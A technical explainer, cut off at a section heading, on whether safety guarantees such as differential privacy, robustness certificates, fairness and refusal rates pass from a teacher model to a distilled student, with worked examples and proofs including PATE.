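# Which Safety Guarantees Survive When One Model Trains Another

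## Guarantees, training stages and distillation

Developers often train a new machine-learning model on the outputs of an older one, a technique called knowledge distillation, or distillation. The older model, the teacher, may supply class labels, probabilities, or whole documents and worked solutions, and the new model, the student, learns to reproduce them. Distillation can transfer much of a large model's ability to a smaller, cheaper one, merge several specialised models, or supply training data where human writing is scarce.

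Some teacher models come with safety guarantees. A hospital may have trained a model so that nobody can use it to tell whether a given patient's record was in the training data. A bank may have checked that its model approves loans at the same rate in two groups of applicants. A chatbot's developer may have measured how often it refuses requests for help with weapons. When a student model replaces the teacher, its users will want to know whether the guarantee still holds.

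### How common training on model outputs is

The practice is routine among developers who document their work. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) traced the ancestry of 15 model families by hand, using technical reports published between 2023 and 2025. It recorded 2,778 dependencies among models, datasets, benchmarks and websites, with some ancestors nine steps away from the finished model. Synthetic data generation was among the most common dependencies involved in making training data. For example, the Allen Institute for AI pretrained its open model OLMo 3 partly on text from OLMo 2.

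In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) built an automated dependency tracer and ran it on four unusually well-documented releases. Of the 1,654 dependencies they verified, 350 were operations on training data, such as generating, filtering or rewriting it, and only 28 were cases of one model inheriting another's weights. *OpenDataArena* (2025) reports that most new open post-training datasets also rework existing resources, in some cases by distilling a stronger teacher. These samples don't establish what share of all models have a teacher somewhere in their past, because they are small and selected and omit undisclosed dependencies.

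Some dependencies are accidental. Anthropic found that an early version of Claude 4 repeated hallucinations from Claude 3 because the company had unintentionally scraped Claude 3's outputs from the web. Hong and colleagues also found that OLMo 3 depended indirectly on Llama 3.1, although its developers avoided using Meta's Llama models directly because of the licence. One of their datasets took prompts from a second dataset, which took them from a third, where Llama 3.1 had rewritten them.

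### A present-day pipeline

A stage is one training step with its own input data and output. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes in detail the about ten stages used to train Nemotron 3.5 Super, a language model with 120 billion parameters.

The model started from the pretrained weights of an earlier one, Nemotron 3 Super. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over a very large body of text. NVIDIA then distilled the model for 1 trillion tokens, with the larger Nemotron 3 Ultra as teacher, and pretrained it further on 100 billion tokens, a tenth of them allotted to Indian languages. Part of that tenth was synthetic. For the twelve main languages, Google's Gemma-4-31B-it translated English documents and graded its own translations from 0 to 100. NVIDIA kept those that scored at least 75 and had Gemma rewrite the rest for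 a second check.

After training the model on long documents and software engineering, NVIDIA fine-tuned it on a smaller set of examples of the desired behaviour. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and is rewarded for good ones. NVIDIA also trained specialist models for video, visual tools and alignment, and distilled them back into Super. Finally, it compressed the model through quantization, which stores numbers at lower precision, here largely in a 4-bit format. A further round of distillation helped recover the lost accuracy. Across 36 benchmarks, the compressed model kept a median of 99.62% of the original's accuracy.

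Four kinds of thing pass between stages in this pipeline:

| What passes | What the next stage does with it | Case in Nemotron 3.5 Super |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Starts training from them | Nemotron 3 Super's weights |
| Probabilities | Uses them as targets, token by token | Nemotron 3 Ultra's predictions |
| Text | Trains on it as data | Gemma's translations |
| Scores | Uses them to keep, drop or reward examples | Gemma's grades, with the cut at 75 |

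A teacher may itself have been trained on another model's output. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes large sets of synthetic questions and answers in that model's pretraining data, so whatever model wrote them also contributed indirectly to Super's training.

Later training stages can also undo what earlier ones achieved. After the software-engineering stage, which used texts of up to 256,000 tokens, Super scored 33.5 on a test of reading at one million tokens. NVIDIA found the loss because it tested that ability again. The score rose to 81.0 after NVIDIA ran an extra stage of 9 billion tokens.

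### Soft labels, temperature and the loss

An ordinary training label names one right answer. A teacher's output contains more, because it spreads probability over all the answers. Suppose a teacher classifies a picture as cat, dog or truck and gives them raw scores (logits) of 6, 4 and 0. The softmax function turns scores z into probabilities:

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

At temperature T = 1, the probabilities are 88% cat, 12% dog and 0.2% truck. At T = 4, they are 55%, 33% and 12%. The order stays the same, but the student gets a much stronger signal that this cat looks more like a dog than a truck. These probabilities are the soft labels, and the label "cat" alone is a hard label.

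The usual loss has a term for the true label and a weighted term for the teacher:

L = (1 − λ) · H(y, p(1)) + λ · T² · H(q(T), p(T))

Here y is the true label, p(T) and q(T) are the student's and teacher's probabilities at temperature T, and H(a, b) = −Σ a_i log b_i is the cross-entropy, which for a fixed a is smallest when b equals a. The weight λ sets how much the teacher counts. The factor T² comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015). The gradients from soft labels shrink as 1/T², so without this factor, changing the temperature would also change the balance between the two terms. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean also found that a small true-label term helps, because a student can rarely match the teacher exactly and it is better for its errors to lean towards the right answer.

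Many developers write the teacher term as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) shows that the cross-entropy equals this divergence plus the teacher's entropy. The teacher is fixed, so its entropy is constant and training is the same with either term.

For Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, the smaller sibling of Super, NVIDIA weighted the KL term at 0.9 and the true-next-token term at 0.1. In the cat picture example at T = 1, if the student's probabilities are 70%, 25% and 5%, the true-label term is −log 0.70 = 0.357 and the divergence from the teacher is 0.105. With the same weights, the loss is 0.1 × 0.357 + 0.9 × 0.105, or about 0.13. For Lightning, NVIDIA kept only the teacher's probabilities for the 128 most likely tokens at each position and combined the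 remaining probability into one extra entry.

Often the developer has no access to the teacher's probabilities and trains the student on text that the teacher wrote, with each token as a hard label. Writers differ on whether to call this distillation. Hong and colleagues used the term only where a technical report used it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines distillation as generating synthetic data with a stronger model in order to transfer that model's ability. A broader definition suits questions about guarantees, because a student can lose or inherit a property whatever the developer's purpose. In this broader sense, distillation is training a student to match a teacher's labels, probabilities, internal features or generated text.

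### The transfer set, and whose text the student sees

The transfer set is the set of inputs on which the developer queries the teacher. Hinton and colleagues said it could be unlabelled data or the teacher's original training set, and reported that the original set works well. The choice may matter little for accuracy, but it matters a great deal for privacy, because reusing the original set brings each person's record into training a second time. *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) kept the transfer set separate from the teachers' training data in one experiment, training teachers on 30,000 small photographs and having them label 14,725 others for the student.

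Language models write one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so distilling them also involves choosing where the training text comes from. In off-policy distillation, the student trains on text from another source, such as human documents, the teacher's answers or the answers of an older version of the student. In on-policy distillation, the current student writes the answer and the teacher supplies its own probabilities at each token.

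The case for the on-policy variant is that a student that closely imitates good text may still make a mistake and end up in a situation the text never covered. Song and Zheng cite a worst-case result from imitation learning in which a small error rate on the expert's path can lead to total error that grows with the square of the task's length, so doubling the length may quadruple the total error. Querying the teacher on the student's path improves on this worst case, provided the teacher can recover from the student's mistakes.

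DeepSeek relies on this method. For the model it presents in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company trained separate specialists in mathematics, coding and other fields and then distilled more than ten of them into one student, which minimised

L = Σ_i w_i · KL(p ‖ q_i)

over text that the student itself wrote, where q_i is the i-th teacher and w_i its weight. The order inside the KL term matters. With the teacher first (forward KL), the student pays for missing answers that the teacher finds likely. With the student first (reverse KL, as here), it pays for answers that the teacher finds unlikely. A student with ten teachers also complicates any claim of inheritance, because some of the teachers may have had the property in question and others not.

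### Formal and empirical guarantees

A formal guarantee rests on a proof. The proof may cover every model that an algorithm could produce from any dataset, or just the exact weights of one finished model. An empirical guarantee is a measured rate on a test distribution. If a chatbot declines 980 of 1,000 harmful requests, its refusal rate is 98%, give or take about 0.9 percentage points of sampling error. This estimate applies to requests drawn in the same way as those 1,000, and it doesn't bound the refusal rate for requests worded differently.

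Jagielski and colleagues point out that distillation by itself offers no rigorous privacy guarantee, so they attacked student models and measured the leakage. Such measurements give only a lower bound, because a better attack may find more. A proof of differential privacy sets an upper limit on leakage that also holds for attacks nobody has thought of yet.

### Differential privacy

Call two datasets D and D′ neighbours if they differ in one person's data. A randomised algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy (DP) if, for every pair of neighbours and every set O of possible outputs,

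Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

In machine learning, M is usually the training procedure and its output is the trained model. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, 2025) stresses that DP is a property of the algorithm, not the dataset, and that the algorithm must be randomized except in trivial cases. Nobody can establish DP by inspecting a finished model alone.

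With ε = 1, the factor e^ε is about 2.7. If a model trained without Ana's record completes her phone number 1% of the time, training with it can raise that to at most 2.7%, plus δ. Ignoring δ, someone who starts at even odds on whether Ana's record was in the data can become at most 73% sure that it was, or odds of 2.7 to 1. δ allows for a small probability that the bound fails, and designers keep it far below one over the number of records.

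The inequality also limits membership inference, an attack that tries to determine whether a record was in the training data. At ε = 1, with δ negligible, an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of non-members can correctly flag at most 2.7% of members. The maximum ratio between these rates is e^ε, which is 1.1 at ε = 0.1 and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8, so the size of ε is the first thing to check in a privacy claim. The unit also matters, because a per-record guarantee is weaker for a person who contributed fifty records.

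### Certified radius

A classifier f has certified radius R at an input x if there is a proof that

f(x + η) = f(x) for every perturbation η with ‖η‖ ≤ R

The proof is a robustness certificate, which can be computed in several ways. For example, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. If the certified radius is 0.5 in Euclidean distance, an adversary can change one number by 0.5, or all of them by 0.009, without changing the predicted class. The certificate covers this image and this classifier. The prediction may still be wrong, since a model can give the same wrong class everywhere within the radius. The true distance to the nearest change of class may also be larger than the certified radius.

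### Demographic parity and equalized odds

Let Ŷ be a model's yes-or-no prediction, Y the true outcome and A the group a person belongs to. Demographic parity requires the same rate of positive predictions in any two groups a and b:

Pr[Ŷ = 1 | A = a] = Pr[Ŷ = 1 | A = b]

Equalized odds requires the same rate among people with the same true outcome:

Pr[Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y] = Pr[Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = y] for y = 0 and y = 1

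Equalized odds and demographic parity can conflict. Suppose 600 of 1,000 applicants in group a would repay a loan, compared with 300 of 1,000 in group b. In both groups, the model approves 90% of those who would repay and 10% of those who would not. This satisfies equalized odds exactly, but the model approves 580 people in group a and 340 in group b, a demographic parity gap of 24 percentage points.

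Both formulas depend on a population as well as a model. The same weights can satisfy demographic parity in one city and violate it in another, and developers normally estimate the rates from a sample, so most claims of fairness are empirical.

### The question

Most reports on a distilled model compare its score on the main task with the teacher's. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, describes a "retention assumption" behind this habit, which is that a student that matches its teacher on the main metric has also kept the other capabilities that matter in use. This does not follow, because the student can match the teacher on that metric and still differ in ways it doesn't measure. Wang cites work on code models in which behavioural checks found discrepancies of up to 62% that accuracy-based evaluation had missed.

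Wang's argument shows that a good score does not prove that a student inherited its teacher's guarantee, which leaves open whether any particular guarantee survives. For differential privacy, the question is whether the inequality still holds for the whole procedure that ends in the student, and so whether the student's training counts as post-processing, a computation that never uses the private data again. For a certificate, the question is whether the student's prediction is also constant within R of x, since the proof was about a different function. A fairness claim depends on the student's rates in each group, on the population where the student will work, and a refusal claim depends on how the student answers the requests the teacher declined. In each case the property may carry over unchanged, carry over with a computable loss, or need to be imposed on the student and checked again.

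## Deciding whether a guarantee can pass to the student

A quick test of whether a student can inherit a guarantee from its teacher by proof alone is whether the input that the guarantee is about can reach the student only through the teacher. Other guarantees need more work. For differential privacy, the input is the training data D. For robustness, fairness and refusals, it is a new case x, such as an image, a loan applicant or a request, which arrives after training has finished.

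### The input test

When a developer distils a private teacher on public inputs, the private data affect the student through a chain:

D → teacher → student

Everything the student contains about D came through the teacher, so if Ana's record hardly affects which teacher comes out of training, it can hardly affect the student either.

A new input x goes straight into the student, and the developer may have deleted the teacher by then. The teacher's answers at other inputs shaped the student's weights, but the student does not use the teacher's answer at x to compute its own. A proof about the teacher's behaviour near x therefore proves nothing about the student's behaviour there.

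A toy case shows how a student can match its teacher on every query and still lose the teacher's guarantees. Suppose a teacher takes a single number as input and answers "yes" if it is 0 or more. At x = 1, its certified radius is 1. The developer queries it at −2, −1, 1 and 2 and trains a student that answers "yes" from 0.9 upwards. The student agrees with the teacher on the whole transfer set, but its certified radius at x = 1 cannot exceed 0.1. Now suppose the number is a credit score and the teacher approves half of each of two groups. If 5% of group a and 25% of group b score between 0 and 0.9, the student approves 45% of group a and 25% of group b. The teacher satisfies demographic parity exactly, but the student has a gap of 20 percentage points.

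| Guarantee | Its input | How the input reaches the student | Does the teacher's guarantee pass on? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Differential privacy | Training data D | Through the teacher | Yes, under the conditions below |
| Robustness certificate | A new input x and its perturbations | Directly | Not automatically |
| Demographic parity, equalized odds | People from a population | Directly | Not automatically |
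| Refusal rate | Requests from a distribution | Directly | Not automatically |

When a guarantee does not pass to the student automatically, the student may still have the property because it imitates the teacher well. A proof may also be possible with an extra assumption, such as a limit on how far the student's outputs differ from the teacher's.

Whether a guarantee carries over depends more on the path from input to output than on the kind of guarantee. Suppose a company keeps its certified teacher running and adds a small program that turns the teacher's class into a message for the user. The message depends only on the class, so if the class is constant within R of x, the message is too. Similarly, if a model receives only a representation of each person, and that representation has the same distribution in every group, the model's outputs also have the same distribution in every group.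 Distillation can't preserve a guarantee this way because it takes the teacher out of use.

### Why differential privacy passes through training

Let M be the randomised algorithm that trains the teacher on D, and suppose it satisfies (ε, δ)-DP. Let F be the whole procedure that turns the teacher into a student, including the queries on the transfer set. The combined procedure, F applied to M(D), then satisfies (ε, δ)-DP with the same ε and δ, by the post-processing theorem.

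Suppose first that F makes no random choices. Take any neighbouring datasets D and D′ and any set S of possible students, for example all those that complete Ana's phone number. Let T be the set of teachers that F turns into a member of S:

T = {t : F(t) ∈ S}

This set is the preimage of S. The student lands in S exactly when the teacher lands in T, so

Pr[F(M(D)) ∈ S] = Pr[M(D) ∈ T]

≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ T] + δ

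= e^ε · Pr[F(M(D′)) ∈ S] + δ

The middle line is the teacher's own guarantee, applied to T. The definition of DP covers every set of outputs, so it covers T even if nobody could describe which teachers T contains.

Real training uses random initial weights and a random order of examples. If r stands for all these choices and F_r is the procedure with r fixed, then F is a mixture of the deterministic procedures F_r. By the argument above, the inequality holds for each r, so it also holds after averaging both sides over r, which leaves δ unchanged.

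For example, ε = 0.69 allows a ratio of 2, ignoring δ. Suppose F uses one of two seeds with equal probability. If D lacks Ana's record, the student completes her number with probability 1% under one seed and 5% under the other, or 3% on average. Adding her record can raise these to at most 2% and 10%, so the average rises to at most 6%, which is still a ratio of 2.

The proof does not depend on the student's size, its architecture or the number of queries, so the student could learn from ten answers or ten million at the same ε and δ. Räisä, Koskela and Honkela (2026) point out in *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity* that many private algorithms use this design, making one intermediate quantity private and then computing freely from it. One example is DP-SGD, which clips each example's gradient and adds noise during training.

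### What the theorem requires

Kifer and Lin (2012), in *An Axiomatic View of Statistical Privacy and Utility*, set out the conditions. The later processing must not use the sensitive data directly, and its randomness must be independent of both the data and the randomness in the private algorithm. Someone building a distillation pipeline should check four things:

- F never reads D again. Using private records as the transfer set breaks this condition, and so does choosing the student's temperature or stopping point by its accuracy on private validation records. Each such use has its own privacy cost, which the developer has to add to the teacher's.
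- The privacy proof covers everything that F receives. If it covers only the labels a teacher gives out, it doesn't extend to a student that also learns from the teacher's internal features.
- F uses fresh random numbers. Suppose a private algorithm publishes a true count of 523 as 530, after adding noise of 7. A script with the same random seed could regenerate the 7 and subtract it.
- The claim about the student uses the same unit, record or person, as the claim about the teacher.

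The guarantee also covers only D. If the transfer set contains other people's emails, the student may memorise them, and the theorem does not protect those people. It does not cover a second copy of Ana's record in the transfer set either.

The theorem holds whatever outside information is used. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (Kifer, Abowd and colleagues, 2022), which explains the privacy protection of the 2020 US census, lists a model that combines the private output with additional data sources among the permitted analyses. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) makes the same point about attackers, using Netflix as an example. Researchers had identified Netflix subscribers in supposedly anonymous records by matching their viewing histories with public film ratings on IMDb. If the release had been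 differentially private, IMDb would help an attacker no more against people in the Netflix data than against people outside it.

Post-processing can also use unlimited computing power, so a privacy definition that holds under post-processing can't count encryption as privacy protection. Kifer and Lin show that if such a definition accepted publishing an encrypted database, it would also have to accept publishing the decrypted one, since decryption is just another computation on the output.

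### A privacy definition that fails

A guarantee about D passes the input test, which checks only the route to the student. The guarantee's definition must also still hold after the processing along that route, and some reasonable-looking privacy definitions don't.

For a particular output y, the privacy loss is the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities on two neighbouring datasets:

ln( Pr[M(D) = y] / Pr[M(D′) = y] )

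Probabilistic DP requires that this loss exceed ε with probability at most δ. It implies (ε, δ)-DP, but the converse is false, although many people think the two definitions are equivalent. *What is δ, and what δifference does it make?* (Canonne, 2021) treats them as equivalent for convenience, then corrects this in a footnote.

Take a maximum ratio of 2, so ε = ln 2, and δ = 0.1. An algorithm has four possible outputs:

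| Output | Probability on D | Probability on D′ | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | Infinite |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

On D, only output 1 has a probability ratio above 2, and it occurs with probability 0.1. The table is symmetric, so the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. The algorithm therefore satisfies probabilistic DP.

If a later stage merges outputs 1 and 2, the merged output has probability 0.7 on D and 0.3 on D′, a ratio of 2.33. This ratio is over the limit, and it occurs with probability 0.7 instead of the permitted 0.1. Probabilistic DP therefore no longer holds, even though the later stage never saw the data and only discarded a distinction. Räisä and colleagues credit Meiser (2018) with the original counterexample of this kind, which also uses four outputs and a merge.

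The attacker gains nothing from the merge. Before it, an attacker who started at even odds between D and D′ became certain after output 1 and 67% sure after output 2. After the merged output, they are 70% sure. The problem is that the definition measures how often the ratio exceeds the limit, but not by how much. Merging spreads the large excess of a rare output over a common one, so the ratio exceeds the limit by a little, but often.

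Ordinary (ε, δ)-DP measures the size of the excess, and here it holds both before and after the merge. Before the merge, output 1 has an excess of 0.1, the whole allowance, and output 2 has none because its ratio is exactly 2. The merged output also meets the bound exactly, since 0.7 = 2 × 0.3 + 0.1.

Merging is common in distillation. A student trained on hard labels receives the same label for many different sets of teacher probabilities, and many different teachers may produce the same student. A developer whose teacher has a probabilistic DP proof should therefore first convert it to (ε, δ)-DP, keeping the same ε and δ, and claim only the converted guarantee for the student.

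Kifer and colleagues give a second example, in which throwing data away raises the probability of a large loss. An algorithm is asked twice whether a patient has cancer, and each answer is independently truthful with probability, say, 75%. If the patient has cancer, both answers are "yes" 56% of the time, which gives a ratio of 9, while mixed answers cancel out and give a ratio of 1. If the second answer is deleted, the remaining answer is "yes" 75% of the time, which gives a ratio of 3. Deletion therefore lowers the largest possible ratio from 9 to 3 but raises the probability of a ratio above 2 from 56% to 75%.

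They also propose repairing the definition by requiring the probability limit to hold after every possible post-processing. The repaired definition is closed under post-processing, but its δ can be much larger. In the four-output example, an attacker can merge outputs 1 and 2 with just under a ninth of the occurrences of output 3. The merged output has a probability of about 0.73 on D and 0.37 on D′, a ratio still slightly above 2 before rounding. The repaired definition therefore gives a δ of about 0.73, compared with 0.1 under the original.

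The same fault appears outside differential privacy. *Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues, 2022) measures how much a single output improves an attacker's chance of guessing something about a secret. A guarantee that limits this leakage except with probability δ can fail after post-processing, and the paper replaces it with one that covers all post-processed outcomes.

### When the privacy level depends on the data

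The proof above assumes that the developer fixed ε before training. In practice, a developer may prefer to fix the accuracy, so they train a teacher with a lot of noise, check it, and reduce the noise until the teacher is accurate enough. The final ε then depends on the private data. Privacy definitions for this case are called ex-post, and Räisä and colleagues worked out which of them are closed under post-processing.

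Räisä and colleagues first had to restate the question, because earlier work computed ε from the algorithm's output, which fails when a later stage changes that output. For example, if ε can be anywhere from 0.1 to 10 depending on how much noise the algorithm used, and a later stage deletes the noise level from the output, a reader would have to assume 10 even if the true value was 0.1. They therefore make the algorithm report ε along with its output. Later processing may use both but can't change the reported ε.

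The table below shows their results with this change. The last column concerns the Brownian mechanism, which releases a statistic with Gaussian noise and then, if needed, less noisy versions of it. It correlates the noise so that the latest version contains everything the earlier ones revealed, so their privacy losses don't add up.

| Ex-post definition | What it limits | Closed under post-processing? | Does the Brownian mechanism satisfy it? |
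| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pure | The loss never exceeds the reported ε | Yes | No |
| Probabilistic | The loss exceeds the reported ε with probability at most δ | No | Yes |
| Approximate | An inequality like that of (ε, δ)-DP, with the reported ε | Unknown | Yes |
| Rényi | An average of a power of the probability ratio | Yes | Yes |

The proof for the pure definition covers discrete and continuous outputs but not every mixture of the two. The probabilistic definition fails because it is the same as probabilistic DP when the reported ε is constant, and the four-output counterexample then applies.

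The Rényi definition takes more explaining. Ordinary Rényi DP of order α > 1 limits the average, over outputs drawn from M(D′), of the probability ratio raised to the power α. Merging outputs can only lower such an average. With α = 2, each output contributes its squared probability on D divided by its probability on D′. Outputs 2 and 3 in the example above contribute 0.36/0.3 + 0.09/0.6 = 1.35 separately, but only 0.81/0.9 = 0.9 when merged. The ex-post version multiplies each ratio term by a factor that depends on the reported ε:

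E[ e^((1−α)ε) · (p(y, ε) / p′(y, ε))^α ] ≤ 1

Here p and p′ are the probabilities of the output y and the reported ε on D and D′, respectively, and the average is over M(D′). If the reported ε can never exceed a cap, the algorithm also satisfies ordinary Rényi DP at that cap, so the developer can quote a fixed figure.

Räisä and colleagues tried this on the Adult census dataset. Their program released noisy summary statistics, generated synthetic records from them and trained a classifier on those records. It then checked the classifier on private validation data and, if the accuracy fell short, moved to the next of seven values of ε between 0.01 and 1. Over 50 runs, the procedure approximately met the accuracy threshold while keeping ε low. Generating the records and training the classifier were post-processing, so they added nothing to the privacy loss. The accuracy check read private records,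 so it had to be private too, with an ε of 0.01. These ε values are for Rényi DP at order 20 and are not directly comparable with the ε of (ε, δ)-DP.

For a developer who tunes a teacher in this way, the Rényi definition is the safest of the four, because it is the only one that both covers the Brownian mechanism and has a proof that the student inherits the guarantee.

### Closure as an axiom

Kifer and Lin treat closure under post-processing as an axiom that any sensible definition of privacy should satisfy. *A Framework for Extracting Semantic Guarantees from Privacy Definitions* (Lin and Kifer, 2018) argues that a data holder who is willing to publish an output must also be willing to publish a histogram built from it, because anyone with the output could build the histogram themselves. A privacy definition that allows the output but not the histogram is therefore inconsistent.

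Kifer and Lin's other axiom, convexity, requires that if two algorithms are each private, tossing a coin to decide which one to run is also private, as long as the coin doesn't depend on the data. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* describes both axioms as consistency checks. A definition that fails either one has a flaw, but passing both doesn't make a definition strong, since one that allowed publishing everything would also pass.

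Kifer and Lin found that, to satisfy the axioms, any inequality that replaces the one in DP must limit the probability on one dataset to a concave function (one whose graph never bends upwards) of the probability p on its neighbour. The DP bound e^ε · p + δ, capped at 1, is concave. They report that very few existing privacy definitions satisfy both axioms and that most of those that do are variants of DP.

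When a definition fails the axioms, Lin and Kifer enlarge it to include every algorithm the axioms require it to accept, and then study what the enlarged definition guarantees. A developer can apply the same idea to an unfamiliar privacy claim by asking what still holds after the least favourable processing.

### Security against singling out

A guarantee can survive any amount of post-processing and still fail in a pipeline that uses the data twice. *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* (Cohen and Nissim, 2020) studies such a case. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, mentions singling out as one way of identifying a person in a dataset. Cohen and Nissim model this as an attacker who sees an algorithm's output and names a condition that exactly one row of the original dataset meets.

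Some of these attempts succeed by luck. In a dataset of 365 random people, the condition "born on 15 March" picks out exactly one person with probability

365 × (1/365) × (364/365)^364 ≈ 37%

without any look at the output. A much more specific condition, such as a vegan concert pianist who was born on 15 March and speaks Dutch, would almost never match anyone by chance. An algorithm is secure against singling out if no attacker can use its output to isolate a row with a probability significantly above the chance level for a condition that specific. The definition assumes that the rows are independent draws from one distribution.

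This security passes from teacher to student. Any attack on the student is also an attack on the teacher, because the attacker could train the student themselves and then run the same attack. The definition covers all attackers, including one who does this.

Two outputs that are each secure on their own may together reveal a row. Cohen and Nissim construct one algorithm that derives a secret key from part of the dataset and publishes it, and another that derives the same key and publishes the last row encrypted with it. The key alone reveals nothing useful about any row, and the encrypted row is unreadable without the key, but someone with both can read the row. Exact counts are a less artificial example. Releasing one is secure, but releasing a number of them that grows faster than the logarithm of the number of rows can let an attacker isolate someone almost every time.

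So a student that learns from one secure teacher is secure. This guarantee doesn't extend to a student that learns from two secure teachers trained on the same records, because nobody has proved anything about the two teachers together. With DP, the pair does have a guarantee, because the two teachers' privacy losses add up to a known total.

Cohen and Nissim also prove that DP implies security against singling out, so a student of a DP teacher has both guarantees. K-anonymity, an older technique that makes each released record match at least k − 1 others on identifying details, does not imply security against singling out. Under mild assumptions, an attacker who sees k-anonymous records can write a condition that matches exactly one row of the original data about 37% of the time, even though a condition that specific would almost never match a row by chance. A developer who trains a student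 on k-anonymous records therefore can't claim that the student is secure against singling out.

### Could a weaker definition do as well?

DP is expensive in accuracy, so developers may look for a weaker definition that still combines well across stages. Blanc, Pires and Pitassi (2025), in *Differential privacy from axioms*, prove a limit on what they can hope to gain. They consider any measure that gives each algorithm a single privacy cost and satisfies four axioms:

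1. Reordering the rows of the dataset, or relabelling the possible values of a row, does not raise the cost.
2. A private algorithm does not let an attacker reconstruct nearly the whole dataset.
3. The cost of running several algorithms on the same data grows more slowly than their number.
4. Using k times as much data can cut the cost by a factor of about k, with the algorithm still doing its job.

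The list does not include post-processing. By the theorem, if an algorithm using n samples is private under any such measure, then some (ε, δ)-DP algorithm solves the same statistical tasks with a number of samples polynomial in n, 1/ε and log(1/δ). That number is about n² with the best known composition rule, provided the range of possible rows is not too small.

The proof starts with an algorithm whose output varies a lot from one fresh sample to another. Blanc and colleagues run many copies of it on the same data, each with the possible values relabelled at random. By the first axiom, every copy is as private as the original. Each copy reveals a little about the dataset, and together they reveal nearly all of it, which the second axiom forbids. The third axiom then implies that the original algorithm had a substantial privacy loss. A sufficiently private algorithm must therefore be stable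 from sample to sample. The fourth axiom provides the extra privacy but requires more data, and earlier work shows how to turn a stable algorithm into a DP one. The theorem fails if any of the four axioms is dropped. Security against singling out, for instance, does not satisfy the third.

The theorem shows that a DP algorithm exists in principle, but not that the original algorithm satisfies DP. A teacher trained on 10,000 records under some other measure still has no DP guarantee, and the DP algorithm might need on the order of 100 million records, before counting the factors for ε and δ. The theorem also does not show that the other measure is closed under post-processing, so anyone who wants to claim that measure for a student has to prove closure separately.

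## Passing differential privacy to a student at no further cost

Once one stage of a pipeline has released a DP output, every model trained on that output alone has the same ε and δ, by the post-processing theorem. The developer's main choice is therefore whether to add the noise when labelling the transfer set, when training a model that writes synthetic text, or during pretraining. Noise in pretraining protects the most people but has so far reduced accuracy the most. In methods such as DPKD and DP-OPD, the student's training also uses private records, which adds further privacy loss.

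### Noisy votes from many teachers

Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, introduced Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE), which adds the noise to the labels. The developer splits the private records into, say, 250 separate parts and trains one teacher on each part, using any learning method and no privacy protection. All the teachers then vote on the class of each unlabelled public input. The developer adds random noise to every vote count and releases only the winning class:

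label(x) = argmax_j { n_j(x) + Lap(1/γ) }

Here n_j(x) is the number of teachers that chose class j, and Lap(1/γ) is Laplace noise with an average size of 1/γ. The student trains on the public inputs and these labels. The developer publishes the student but never the teachers, which may have memorised records.

Ana's record is in one part, so it affects only one teacher and can move at most one vote from one class to another. Moving a vote changes two counts by 1 each. Each change can alter the probability of a given winner by a factor of at most e^γ, so each label satisfies DP with ε = 2γ and δ = 0. With γ = 0.05, the noise has an average size of 20 and each label has an ε of 0.1.

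The argument holds however the affected teacher changes, so a developer who puts all of each person's records in one part gets a per-person guarantee with the same ε. If Ana's records are spread over ten parts, they can change ten votes, and the stated ε covers only one record at a time.

### Why agreement makes a label cheaper

Suppose the public input is an image of a handwritten digit. Of 250 teachers, 230 vote "7", 15 vote "1" and 5 vote "9". If g_j is the winner's lead over class j, the probability q that the noise changes the winner is at most

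q ≤ Σ_j (2 + γ·g_j) / (4·exp(γ·g_j))

With γ = 0.05, the lead of 215 over "1" contributes 0.00007, the lead of 225 over "9" contributes 0.00004, and each of the seven digits without votes contributes 0.00003. The total is 0.00035. The released label is therefore almost certain to be "7" whether or not Ana's record was in the data, so it reveals almost nothing about her.

To turn this into a privacy cost, Papernot and colleagues use the log-moment α(l), the logarithm of the average of e^(l × privacy loss). These costs add up over labels, and a total α(l) gives ε = (α(l) + ln(1/δ)) / l. Two bounds hold for each label, and the developer may use the smaller:

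α(l) ≤ 2γ²·l·(l + 1)

α(l) ≤ ln( (1 − q)·((1 − q)/(1 − e^(2γ)·q))^l + q·e^(2γl) )

The first bound ignores the votes and gives 0.36 at l = 8. The second gives 0.0007 for the vote above, about 500 times less. If the teachers had split 130 to 120 between "7" and "1", the noise could have changed the winner up to 40% of the time. The second bound would then be larger than the first, so the first bound's 0.36 would apply to that label.

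For 100 labels at δ = 10⁻⁵, the first bound gives a total ε of 5.3 at the best choice of l. If all 100 votes were as clear as the 230-vote example, the second bound would give 1.4 at l = 8. In the paper's experiment on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, 100 real labels had a total ε of 2.04.

### Why the teachers can answer only so many queries

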